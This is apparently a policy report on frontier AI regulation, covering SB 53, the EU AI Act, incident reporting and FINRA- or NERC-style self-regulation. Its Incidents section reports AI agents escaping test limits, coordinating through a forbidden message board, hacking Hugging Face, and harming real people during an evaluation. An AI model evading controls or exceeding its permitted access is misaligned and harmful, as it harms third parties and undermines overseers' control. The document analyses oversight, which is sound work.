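SB 53's limit of 10^26 operations refers to training compute, the total calculation used to make a model. The EU has a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Legislators like these thresholds because a developer can estimate its compute before training begins, and outsiders can roughly check the estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran.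 Under SB 53, the Department of Technology should favour definitions with both advantages.

But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer could match a model at California's threshold with an eighth of the compute two years later, and the law would not cover the new model. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the rate for a dangerous skill such as hacking could be quite different.

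Cheaper computing has the opposite effect, because companies well behind the leaders cross the compute threshold with models that are no longer unusual, and the law then burdens developers it was not aimed at. Raising the threshold to spare them will miss more of the efficient models, while lowering it will cover more of the harmless ones. Training compute also leaves out what a model gains afterwards from a better scaffold or more computing time per task, although SB 53 does count later training, such as fine-tuning.

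The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, considering factors such as its number of users. California's Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, but left that problem to later laws.

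Developers know most about how efficient training has become, but they should not set the compute threshold that decides whether the law applies to them. A public agency with technical staff would be a better choice, if the law gave it the power to set the threshold and specified what the threshold is for. The agency could use compute only to decide which models need testing, and use the test results to decide which ones may be released. An outdated threshold would then do less damage, especially if the agency kept it low, because a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary test.

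### Incidents

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They had coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to use. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

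Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier models. During one of its hacking evaluations, its agents took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It reported the incident in August and could resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could act that quickly because it was changing its own procedures and needed nobody else's consent. During the pause, however, the government had less new evidence about the most dangerous models.

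Incidents attract attention and expose dangers that nobody thought to measure, but only after people have been harmed. Near misses are more useful for revising a rule, though SB 53 requires developers to report very few of them.

Under that law, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model, or having its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stolen, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident without any harm counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

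The hacking of Hugging Face might therefore not have been reportable. There is no sign that anyone was hurt, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only evaded its limits.

The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish anonymised, combined information about them once a year. A standard-setting body could learn how many incidents there had been, but perhaps not which safeguard had failed. For that, it would need confidential access to the reports. The law lets the office share them with other public agencies, but its list of permitted recipients does not include private standards bodies.

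*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of SB 53 that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also treats incident reporting as unfinished. It describes an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench bad policies but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 addresses this by trusting developers to design their own safety practices, while requiring them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check. The study concludes that California still has to build its capacity for evaluation, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also predicts that early choices, such as how much detail a framework must contain and how officials sort incident reports, will affect the state's approach for years. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's mistakes could spread.

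The later jobs of the study's contributors also illustrate how few people have the necessary expertise. Since finishing the study, one author has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the office that receives the incident reports. California will often have to draw its experts from the same small group as the companies, though these moves don't show that the study favoured anyone.

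### Alerts from outsiders

Outsiders may notice a problem long before the next review date, but SB 53 gives them only a weak way to raise it. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but "may" review the public's. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities about a serious danger.

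The EU's scientific panel, whose 60 experts advise the Commission's AI Office, has more power. A simple majority can issue a "qualified alert", with the relevant facts and reasons, if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, request safety measures or designate the model as a systemic risk, which brings further duties. A third of the members can also authorise a request for information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse to pass the request on.

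The panel's members can't have conflicts of interest with AI providers, must publish their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. These rules make the panel more independent of industry than the committees that write the EU's standards. The rules also exclude most people with direct knowledge of unreleased models, so the panel will probably have to rely on published results and whatever the AI Office shows it.

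The panel was only six months old in early December 2026 and had apparently issued no public alerts, so it is hard to say how the Commission would respond to one. The Commission invited applications on 16 June 2025 and announced the members 350 days later in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), when the duties for general-purpose models had already applied for ten months. Members serve renewable two-year terms. If the Commission wants new members and takes as long again to appoint them, it will have to start by mid-2027 to avoid a gap.

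An alert leads to action on one model and may leave the underlying rule unchanged. The law could let a similar panel ask whether the hacking test still worked, and require the body to publish an answer within 30 days. The body could decline to revise the test, but it would have to give reasons that outsiders could check.

### Where the evidence comes from

Developers are the first to learn what a new model can do. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of any large developer's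 annual revenue, so the law depends a good deal on companies caring about their reputations.

Reports from companies that choose their own tests are also difficult to compare. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. These would help a standard-setting body, but if developers designed the measurements together, a danger they all overlooked would be missing from every report.

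Government testers can design their own tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Several other national institutes use its testing software. In June 2025, the Commerce Department reorganised the American equivalent, which is part of NIST, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It made CAISI industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. In October 2026, AISI called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is apparently its new name, since TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump had just officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence".

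The AI Security Institute (AISI) also wants its evidence to lead to standards. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) says that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, partly because risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. AISI plans to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

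Best practice can change faster than a formal standard because nobody has to vote on it, but international agreement still takes time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that a network of government institutes founded in 2024 completed its first guidance on evaluation in July 2026. If a formal committee then spent three years turning such guidance into a standard, most of the advantage in speed would be lost. A standards body could instead refer to AISI's current guidance and let AISI update it, but AISI would then be setting part of the rule, which it says it doesn't want to do.

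Independent evaluators such as METR can criticise both companies and governments, but they work on terms that developers accept, such as Anthropic's right to redact METR's assessment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing firms working in sensitive areas, and that Britain's national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. Certification would help buyers recognise competent testers, but a developer could still choose the most lenient certified firm, so a regulator might have to assign the tester.

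Public incident databases can record failures without developers' permission. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, relies largely on news reports, so it is better at recording harm to the public than failures inside a company. It may include an agent that escapes a test and breaks into another business, but probably not one that its developer catches in time.

### Who grants access

Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model unless the company provides it, and AISI has no legal power to demand one. In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported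 in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had already declined, within the previous month, to submit another model.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the American government had reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, so an interruption that long could use up all the time a tester had before a release.

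AISI published its plan for best practice the day after news of the reversal. It may sincerely believe that voluntary cooperation works better than compulsion, but it also depends on developers' goodwill, which gives it a practical reason not to ask for binding rules.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats this dependence as a gap in British law. The committee of MPs praises AISI's work but notes that it is not a regulator. The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. Its list of ten gaps includes the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release. It wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. The government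 doesn't have to accept the committee's recommendations.

| Jurisdiction | Legal right to examine models in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | None; AISI relies on voluntary access |
| United States, federal | No general right in statute; testing relies on agreements with developers |
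| California | None under SB 53; the state receives risk summaries and incident reports |

The EU's right is the strongest, but the AI Act mainly regulates models on the European market and largely exempts pre-market research and testing. So none of the four gives a public tester a routine legal right to examine every new model before release.

Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model there. Developers would have some reason to comply, because any that refused would lose their British customers. But the committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and a British law could not make an American company defy its own government. If the US government forbade early access, AISI would have to wait, and Britain would have to choose between doing without the model and accepting it untested.

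## How a new version becomes binding

A standard-setting body may revise its hacking test within weeks while the law still requires the old version. Whether the new version takes legal effect depends on how the law refers to the standard. Legislators can name one dated version or whichever version is current. They can also accept the standard as one of several ways to comply, or let an agency change the details. Companies and government buyers can also write the standard into their contracts.

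### Dated editions

American agencies often make a private standard binding through incorporation by reference. The agency names the standard in a regulation, which gives the text the same force as if the agency had printed it in full. Federal rules limit the incorporation to the edition the agency names. If the standards body publishes a newer edition, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its regulation.

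Agencies can take decades to update a rule that cites an old edition of a standard. Under a rule from the early 1970s, forklifts bought after 15 February 1972 had to meet the design requirements of a 1969 standard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, did not propose to recognise the 2018 edition until February 2022. In the meantime, it could overlook the use of a newer edition that protected workers equally well, but it could not use the old rule to require the newer edition's improvements.

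To amend a regulation, an agency normally has to go through notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it publishes a proposal, invites comments, considers them and publishes a final rule with its reasons. Comment periods commonly last 30 to 60 days, and the final rule usually can't take effect until 30 days after publication, or 60 if its economic effects are large. The White House may also review an important rule for up to 90 days before the agency proposes it, and for up to 90 more before the final version is published. Two full reviews, a 60-day comment period and a 30-day wait add up to nine months, not counting the time the agency spends writing.

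In practice, the writing and analysis take much longer. GAO reported in 2009 that 16 significant rules had taken about four years on average. Changing the date in a citation should be quicker, perhaps a year, but only if nobody objects strongly to the new edition's contents.

An agency can skip the proposal if it has "good cause", meaning notice would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. It may then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes comments. For uncontroversial changes, it can use a direct final rule, which takes effect unless someone objects. GAO found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal.

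Neither exception suits the hacking test very well. A single developer's objection would stop a direct final rule. Courts read "good cause" narrowly, and an agency would struggle to call every new model an emergency when developers release one every few months. An interim rule also doesn't expire automatically, so an agency that likes the result has little reason to answer the comments later.

### The current edition

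A law that cites "the current edition" of a standard removes this delay. American drug law has worked roughly this way for more than a century. A private nonprofit publishes the United States Pharmacopeia, and a drug sold under a name listed in it must meet its standards of strength, quality and purity or state on the label how it differs. The nonprofit can change those standards without a new regulation. If the nonprofit's tests are inadequate and it doesn't fix them within a reasonable time, the Food and Drug Administration can write its own tests.

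A law on toys gives the agency more control. Since 2008, any revision that the private organisation ASTM International makes to its toy safety standard becomes binding after 180 days, unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission finds within the first 90 days that it does not improve safety. Unlike OSHA, the commission does not have to act for a new edition to replace the old one.

In both cases the private author decides what the law requires unless an official intervenes. This may be tolerable for a method of measuring drug purity. But with the hacking test, the author would decide who may release a product, and developers on its committee could vote to change a rival's legal duties.

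### Safe harbours

Legislators can limit the power of whoever writes a standard by making the standard optional. A safe harbour protects companies that follow a certain standard but lets others comply in another way. The EU's harmonised standards work like this, but a company that follows a revised edition isn't presumed to comply until the Commission cites that edition in the Official Journal. Citation took 94 days for the first edition of EN 18286.

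American states have tied safe harbours more directly to the latest version of a framework. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives a business a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. After a revision, the business has a year to conform to the new version. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of a NIST framework.

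A developer that dislikes the hacking test could choose another method, so it wouldn't be forced to follow a privately written test. Someone would still have to judge whether its method was as good. If a court considered that question only after an attack, the test would have encouraged careful developers to update but done little to stop a careless one from releasing its model.

### Delegated powers

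A legislature can also let a public authority change parts of a law. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend the compute threshold for systemic risk through a delegated act, a measure that alters non-essential details without the full legislative procedure. California's technology department can only recommend a new threshold.

The Commission consults national experts and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of feedback. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. The act takes effect if neither objects. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts, so elected politicians keep final control without having to vote on every change.

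Four or five months is much less time than most lawmaking takes, but the Commission can change only what legislators have left open. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable over time. That assumption poorly suits agents that plan, use tools and adapt as they work. A new compute threshold would not correct this problem, and changing the Act's basic structure would require new legislation.

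### Contracts and procurement

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require merchants to follow a data security standard, PCI DSS, as a condition of taking card payments. A council founded by five card companies writes the standard, and no agency has to approve a new version. Changes can still be slow. The council published version 4.0 in March 2022, withdrew the previous version two years later and left some of the new requirements optional until March 2025. It presumably gave so much notice because so many merchants had to adapt. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a contract could set them much shorter deadlines.

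A government can use its own purchases in the same way. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests that federal agencies could buy only from developers that comply with standards CAISI has approved. They could start before Congress passes a law. A single agency could put the latest test into its next contract, although a purchasing rule for the whole government would normally need a public comment period too.

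Government contracts are a less reliable way to make a new version binding than they look, because a ministry can waive the test if it badly wants a new model. A developer can also ignore the test if it doesn't need the government's business.

### Why an American agency must approve the text

If Congress makes the hacking test compulsory and lets a private body write it, a federal agency will have to supervise that body. The private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving private people unsupervised governmental authority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine's outlines to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers agree on wages and hours that also bound smaller competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers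 proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them.

The supervision can be light. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned the universal service fund, which helps make telecommunications available across the country. A private company estimates the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the figures to set what carriers must pay. Challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court said it was enough that the private recommendations could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

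The horse-racing cases show that a court can strike down a system in which the agency can't refuse a private body's rules. In 2020 Congress put the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation, in charge of writing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the arrangement in November 2022. Within six weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, in wording borrowed from the law on stockbrokers.

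That amendment satisfied the Fifth Circuit on rulemaking, but in June 2026 the court held that the authority's enforcement powers were still unconstitutional. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) objected that the authority could investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's approval. The FTC could review a fine later, but by then the penalty might already have taken effect, and some of those accused would have settled. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could reverse sanctions and could write a rule requiring the authority to ask permission first.

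The two courts' disagreement was still unresolved on 8 September 2026, with petitions from both cases pending at the Supreme Court. In the Sixth Circuit case, the federal government and the authority had twice received more time to respond, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). Almost six years after Congress passed the horse-racing law, nobody could be sure which parts of it would survive. A private AI regulator could face a similar wait.

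Courts are also questioning the powers of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA tried to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review the decision. In November 2024 another appeals court found this likely unconstitutional by two votes to one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* reports that the majority stressed that FINRA was not enforcing federal law in that proceeding, while Judge Walker would have blocked the proceeding entirely. A body that enforced a hacking test required by Congress might therefore be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than FINRA was.

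Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, applied these cases to AI in an August 2026 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Supporters of a FINRA for AI want a private body because it could update its tests faster than an agency. But if that body can keep a model off the market, the Constitution requires approvals, appeals and fair procedures, which bring back much of the delay. In the abstract of a longer paper, printed in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that government lacks the expertise and speed to judge frontier models alone, but warns that supporters of self-regulation may not fully acknowledge the legal barriers.

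Frazier's remedy is to separate the functions. Private bodies could write tests, carry out audits, and update technical standards continuously. An agency would make any decision that blocked a release or imposed a penalty, or would review it promptly before it took effect, with deadlines for those reviews set by law. This seems a good way to divide the work on tasks and scaffolds, but it doesn't solve the problem for the pass mark, because a new pass mark is a technical update that can also keep a particular model off the market.

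Starting with a voluntary body would postpone the dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* recommends this and calls compulsory participation the "constitutional hinge". But until Congress made participation compulsory, a developer could avoid a stricter test by leaving the body.

### The European judgments

EU law also limits delegation to private bodies. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European authority could not give wide policy discretion to private agencies that ran a scrap metal scheme. Harmonised standards fit within this limit more easily than compulsory rules would, because companies can comply with the law in other ways and the Commission decides whether to cite each standard.

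In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court considered the legal effect of that citation. An Irish builder had sued its supplier over crushed rock that swelled and damaged a Dublin youth centre, and the dispute partly concerned a harmonised standard for such material. The Court ruled that it could interpret the standard, even though a private body had written it, because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, monitored its drafting and published its reference, which gave it legal effects. The ruling also gave the Commission a reason to check drafts more carefully, which probably makes each new edition take longer.

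If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it without paying. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed those interests. The ruling weakened a business model that relies on selling standards, though it did not abolish copyright in them. In 2023 an American appeals court had similarly held that the same nonprofit could post standards that federal regulations incorporate.

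Developers and researchers probably wouldn't buy every edition of a hacking test that changed every few months, so free access would suit the body that revised it if it had another source of money. Secret tasks are harder to reconcile with these judgments. If the law requires a model to pass a test, a developer can argue that the questions are part of the law. The body could answer that only the published part of the test is law and that the secret tasks are more like exam papers. EU law on access to documents also has an exception for public security, which might cover the secret tasks.

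### Testing a provisional update

Suppose Congress lets a private body tighten the hacking test provisionally. The body discovers that some models pass the test but can break into a network when several copies divide the work. It adds tasks to detect this and publishes the update, which takes effect 14 days later. The update lapses after 180 days unless the supervising agency confirms it. The body may not use this procedure to loosen the test.

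The table compares this with slower and faster routes. It assumes that the body needs 30 days to turn its evidence into a finished text and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Route | Wait after the text is finished | Age of evidence when the update takes effect | Growth in time horizon by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law cites the current edition | None | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Provisional update | 14 days | 44 days | 1.3 times |
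| Agency approves within 60 days | 60 days | 90 days | 1.8 times |
| EU delegated act, without an extension | About 120 days | About 150 days | 2.6 times |
| American rulemaking lasting a year | 365 days | 395 days | 12 times |

The provisional route is far faster than ordinary rulemaking, but only 46 days faster than approval within 60 days, the FTC's limit for horse-racing rules. Most of the time saved comes from giving the agency a short deadline. Congress might reasonably accept the extra 46 days for routine updates and keep the provisional route for serious surprises.

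If updates may only tighten a test, the rules must define "tighten" precisely, because new tasks may be harder for most models but easier for one that happens to be good at them. The simplest solution is to keep the old test in force and require models to pass both the old and new tests until the agency decides. The update then couldn't allow a model that fails the old test to pass. Developers would have to pay for two tests, and the extra one might delay a release by a week or two.

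The 14-day version would probably fail in court, because the update would bind developers before any official had agreed to it. In *Consumers' Research* the Supreme Court relied on the fact that nothing took effect without the agency's approval. The horse-racing plaintiffs similarly complained that a rule might bind them before the FTC had time to change it. Duncan replied that the FTC could delay the rule's effective date, and that a possible gap was not enough to strike down the whole law. That reasoning would help the body little, because horse-racing rules, unlike the 14-day updates, take effect only after the FTC approves them.

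An official could fix this defect by signing the update during the 14 days. The Court's phrase "regardless of how freely given" suggests that a quick decision would be enough, and the full review could follow within the 180 days. Thomas notes that some courts also expect the agency to be able to edit the text, so the law should give the agency that power.

The agency would then be making a binding rule without notice and comment. Congress would have to authorise this, as it has for dangerous drugs. If a new drug poses an imminent hazard, the attorney general can ban it temporarily after 30 days' notice. The ban expires after two years, or three if extended, unless the government completes the normal procedure. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The precedent helps only partly, because a public official, not a private body, chose what to ban.

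Even with an official's signature, other objections would remain, including one under the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires people who exercise significant federal authority to take office in particular ways, by default through nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. The Fifth Circuit held that it does not apply to the horse-racing authority's directors because the authority is private. But Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that the directors need the same appointment as federal officers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, makes the same objection to FINRA. If the Supreme Court agreed, the body could probably still give advice, but the agency might have to take over any decision with legal force. Letting the president appoint the body's leaders would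 answer the objection but make the body somewhat less independent of politicians.

Developers could also object that the process was unfair. A company may have spent months preparing a model under the old test, only to learn two weeks before release that it must pass another. Limiting provisional updates to tightening the rules does not protect the company if rivals on the body's board are behind the change. In the horse-racing case, the trial court rejected a claim of self-interest because the plaintiffs had not shown that the directors had a financial stake in regulating competitors. A board that included frontier developers' employees could not rely on that reasoning. The law should bar those employees from voting on provisional updates. It should also let an affected developer ask the agency for a quick exemption, with the old test and temporary safeguards applying to its model in the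 meantime.

Finally, the body could reissue an update each time it lapsed, and so never need the agency to confirm it. The law could prevent this by allowing a second provisional update on the same point only if the body had new evidence. But developers would then have a reason to lobby the agency to let the update lapse by doing nothing for 180 days. Requiring the agency to publish a decision, with reasons, before the update lapsed would at least let the public challenge the decision and the courts review it.

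## Who governs and pays: supervised self-regulation and the plans for frontier AI

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body of an industry's members that writes and enforces rules for them. In the United States, a public agency usually supervises it and approves, rejects or amends those rules. American stockbrokers and electricity companies have worked under such bodies for years. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a similar body for frontier AI. When the government failed to agree on one, they began planning their own, which no public agency would supervise.

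### FINRA: a clock for the supervisor

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 stockbroking firms. According to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), every brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA can fine its members, suspend them or bar them for life, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, in separate elections for small, medium and large firms.

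After publishing a rule proposed by FINRA, the SEC has 45 days by law to approve it, reject it or open a formal review. It can extend this to 90 days, and a formal review must end within 240 days of publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule takes effect as if it had been approved. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.3 in 45 days and about 4.6 in 240 days.

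FINRA has no such deadline while it works out what to propose. It asked for comments on a new rule about brokers' outside jobs in February 2018 and on a replacement in March 2025.

The best-documented case of capture concerns FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded there. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers hardly ever used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over the NASD, and it required more public seats on the board. Christie and Schultz could spot the pattern because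 they had the price records, but outsiders have no comparable records of how frontier developers test their models.

Adding public governors to FINRA's board did not remove the industry's advantages elsewhere. FINRA also runs the arbitration system in which customers bring claims against brokers. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examines two decades of these cases. Both sides choose from the same randomly generated list of arbitrators, but the firms know much more about how each one tends to rule. Arbitrators earn money only if the parties pick them, so they have a reason to favour the firms even if the industry lacks a majority on the board.

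Bernard Madoff, who had served on the NASD's board, ran an enormous fraud for years, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office after it was exposed. But the SEC also missed the fraud despite repeated tips, so the case is weak evidence that a public agency would have done better.

The SEC has gradually taken more control over the private bodies that regulate brokers. William O. Douglas, who chaired it in the 1930s, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it, according to a Cato Institute essay. After gaps appeared in the private bodies' work, Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to review and change their rules. Hester Peirce, later an SEC commissioner, argued in 2015 that FINRA was no longer really self-regulatory and was not properly accountable to the industry, the public or the government. Critics fault FINRA both for being too close to brokers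 and for being too much like a government agency. Both criticisms can be right, because the SEC can supervise FINRA's rules closely with little effect on who picks the arbitrators.

### NERC: standards by industry ballot

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that keep the high-voltage grid running, including one on how far operators must keep trees from power lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States, where they have been mandatory since 2007. NERC's trustees, apart from its chief executive, must be independent of the industry, but the industry votes on each standard before the trustees do.

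A team made up largely of company engineers writes the draft. Companies and other interested parties then join a ballot pool, which NERC divides into segments such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. At least three-quarters of the pool must vote, and the draft needs two-thirds of the vote, which NERC weights by segment so that one large group can't outvote all the others. The first comment period normally lasts 45 days, and a draft that fails goes back for revision and another ballot. After the trustees adopt a standard, FERC can approve it or send it back but can't edit it. The law sets no deadline for FERC's decision.

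An ordinary standard often takes a year or two to reach FERC, but NERC can work much faster when ordered to. In April 2013 gunmen fired on an electricity substation near San Jose, California. On 7 March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security. NERC shortened its comment periods, held the ballots and filed the standard after 77 days. FERC then took 181 days to approve it. This standard was easier to write than a pass mark for the hacking test would be, because owners of critical substations could choose their own protective measures.

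NERC was far slower when FERC did not order it to act. After a cold spell caused blackouts in Texas and neighbouring states in February 2011, investigators recommended that power plants prepare better for winter. NERC issued voluntary guidance. A worse storm in February 2021 left millions of Texans without electricity and killed more than 200 people. The first mandatory cold-weather requirements took effect in April 2023, nearly twelve years after the recommendation.

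Industry ballots can also put deadlines at risk. In October 2023 FERC ordered a series of standards for wind, solar and battery plants, the first due about a year later. Companies voted down drafts of one that required these plants to stay connected during grid disturbances. In August 2024 NERC's trustees used, for the first time, a special power to bypass ordinary balloting when a failed vote would leave a FERC order unmet. Companies approved a revised draft that October, and NERC met the deadline. In 2025 the trustees appointed a task force to redesign the whole process and make it faster.

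NERC's early cybersecurity standards are the best evidence of how companies can weaken a rule without breaking it. The standards applied to critical assets, but each company decided which of its assets were critical. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote that only 29% of the companies that owned or ran power plants had identified at least one. Some small companies probably had none, but Assante was worried enough to ask the industry to look again. Fixed criteria did not replace the companies' own judgement until July 2016. Developers could weaken the hacking test in the same way if they could decide which of their models counted as frontier models.

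### From Google's proposal to a body without a supervisor

In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The developers wanted rules they could plan around, but they did not all propose the same kind of regulator. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would have built on CAISI, the government's testing centre. It would also have overridden state laws after writing much of their content into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a regulator modelled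 on the Federal Aviation Administration, a public agency, SiliconANGLE reported.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, and names FINRA and NERC as models. Walker (2026) announced the plan on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The industry would pay for the FARO, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it. Independent directors would share the board with industry representatives. The FARO could pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances.

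Until the FARO had agreed on tests, each developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer could respond to the findings before the report became final, and the report would stay confidential. The audit could catch a developer that broke its commitments, but it would not check whether those commitments were strong enough. Like the EU's code of practice, it would fail Just Security's test because the developer would still choose the standard.

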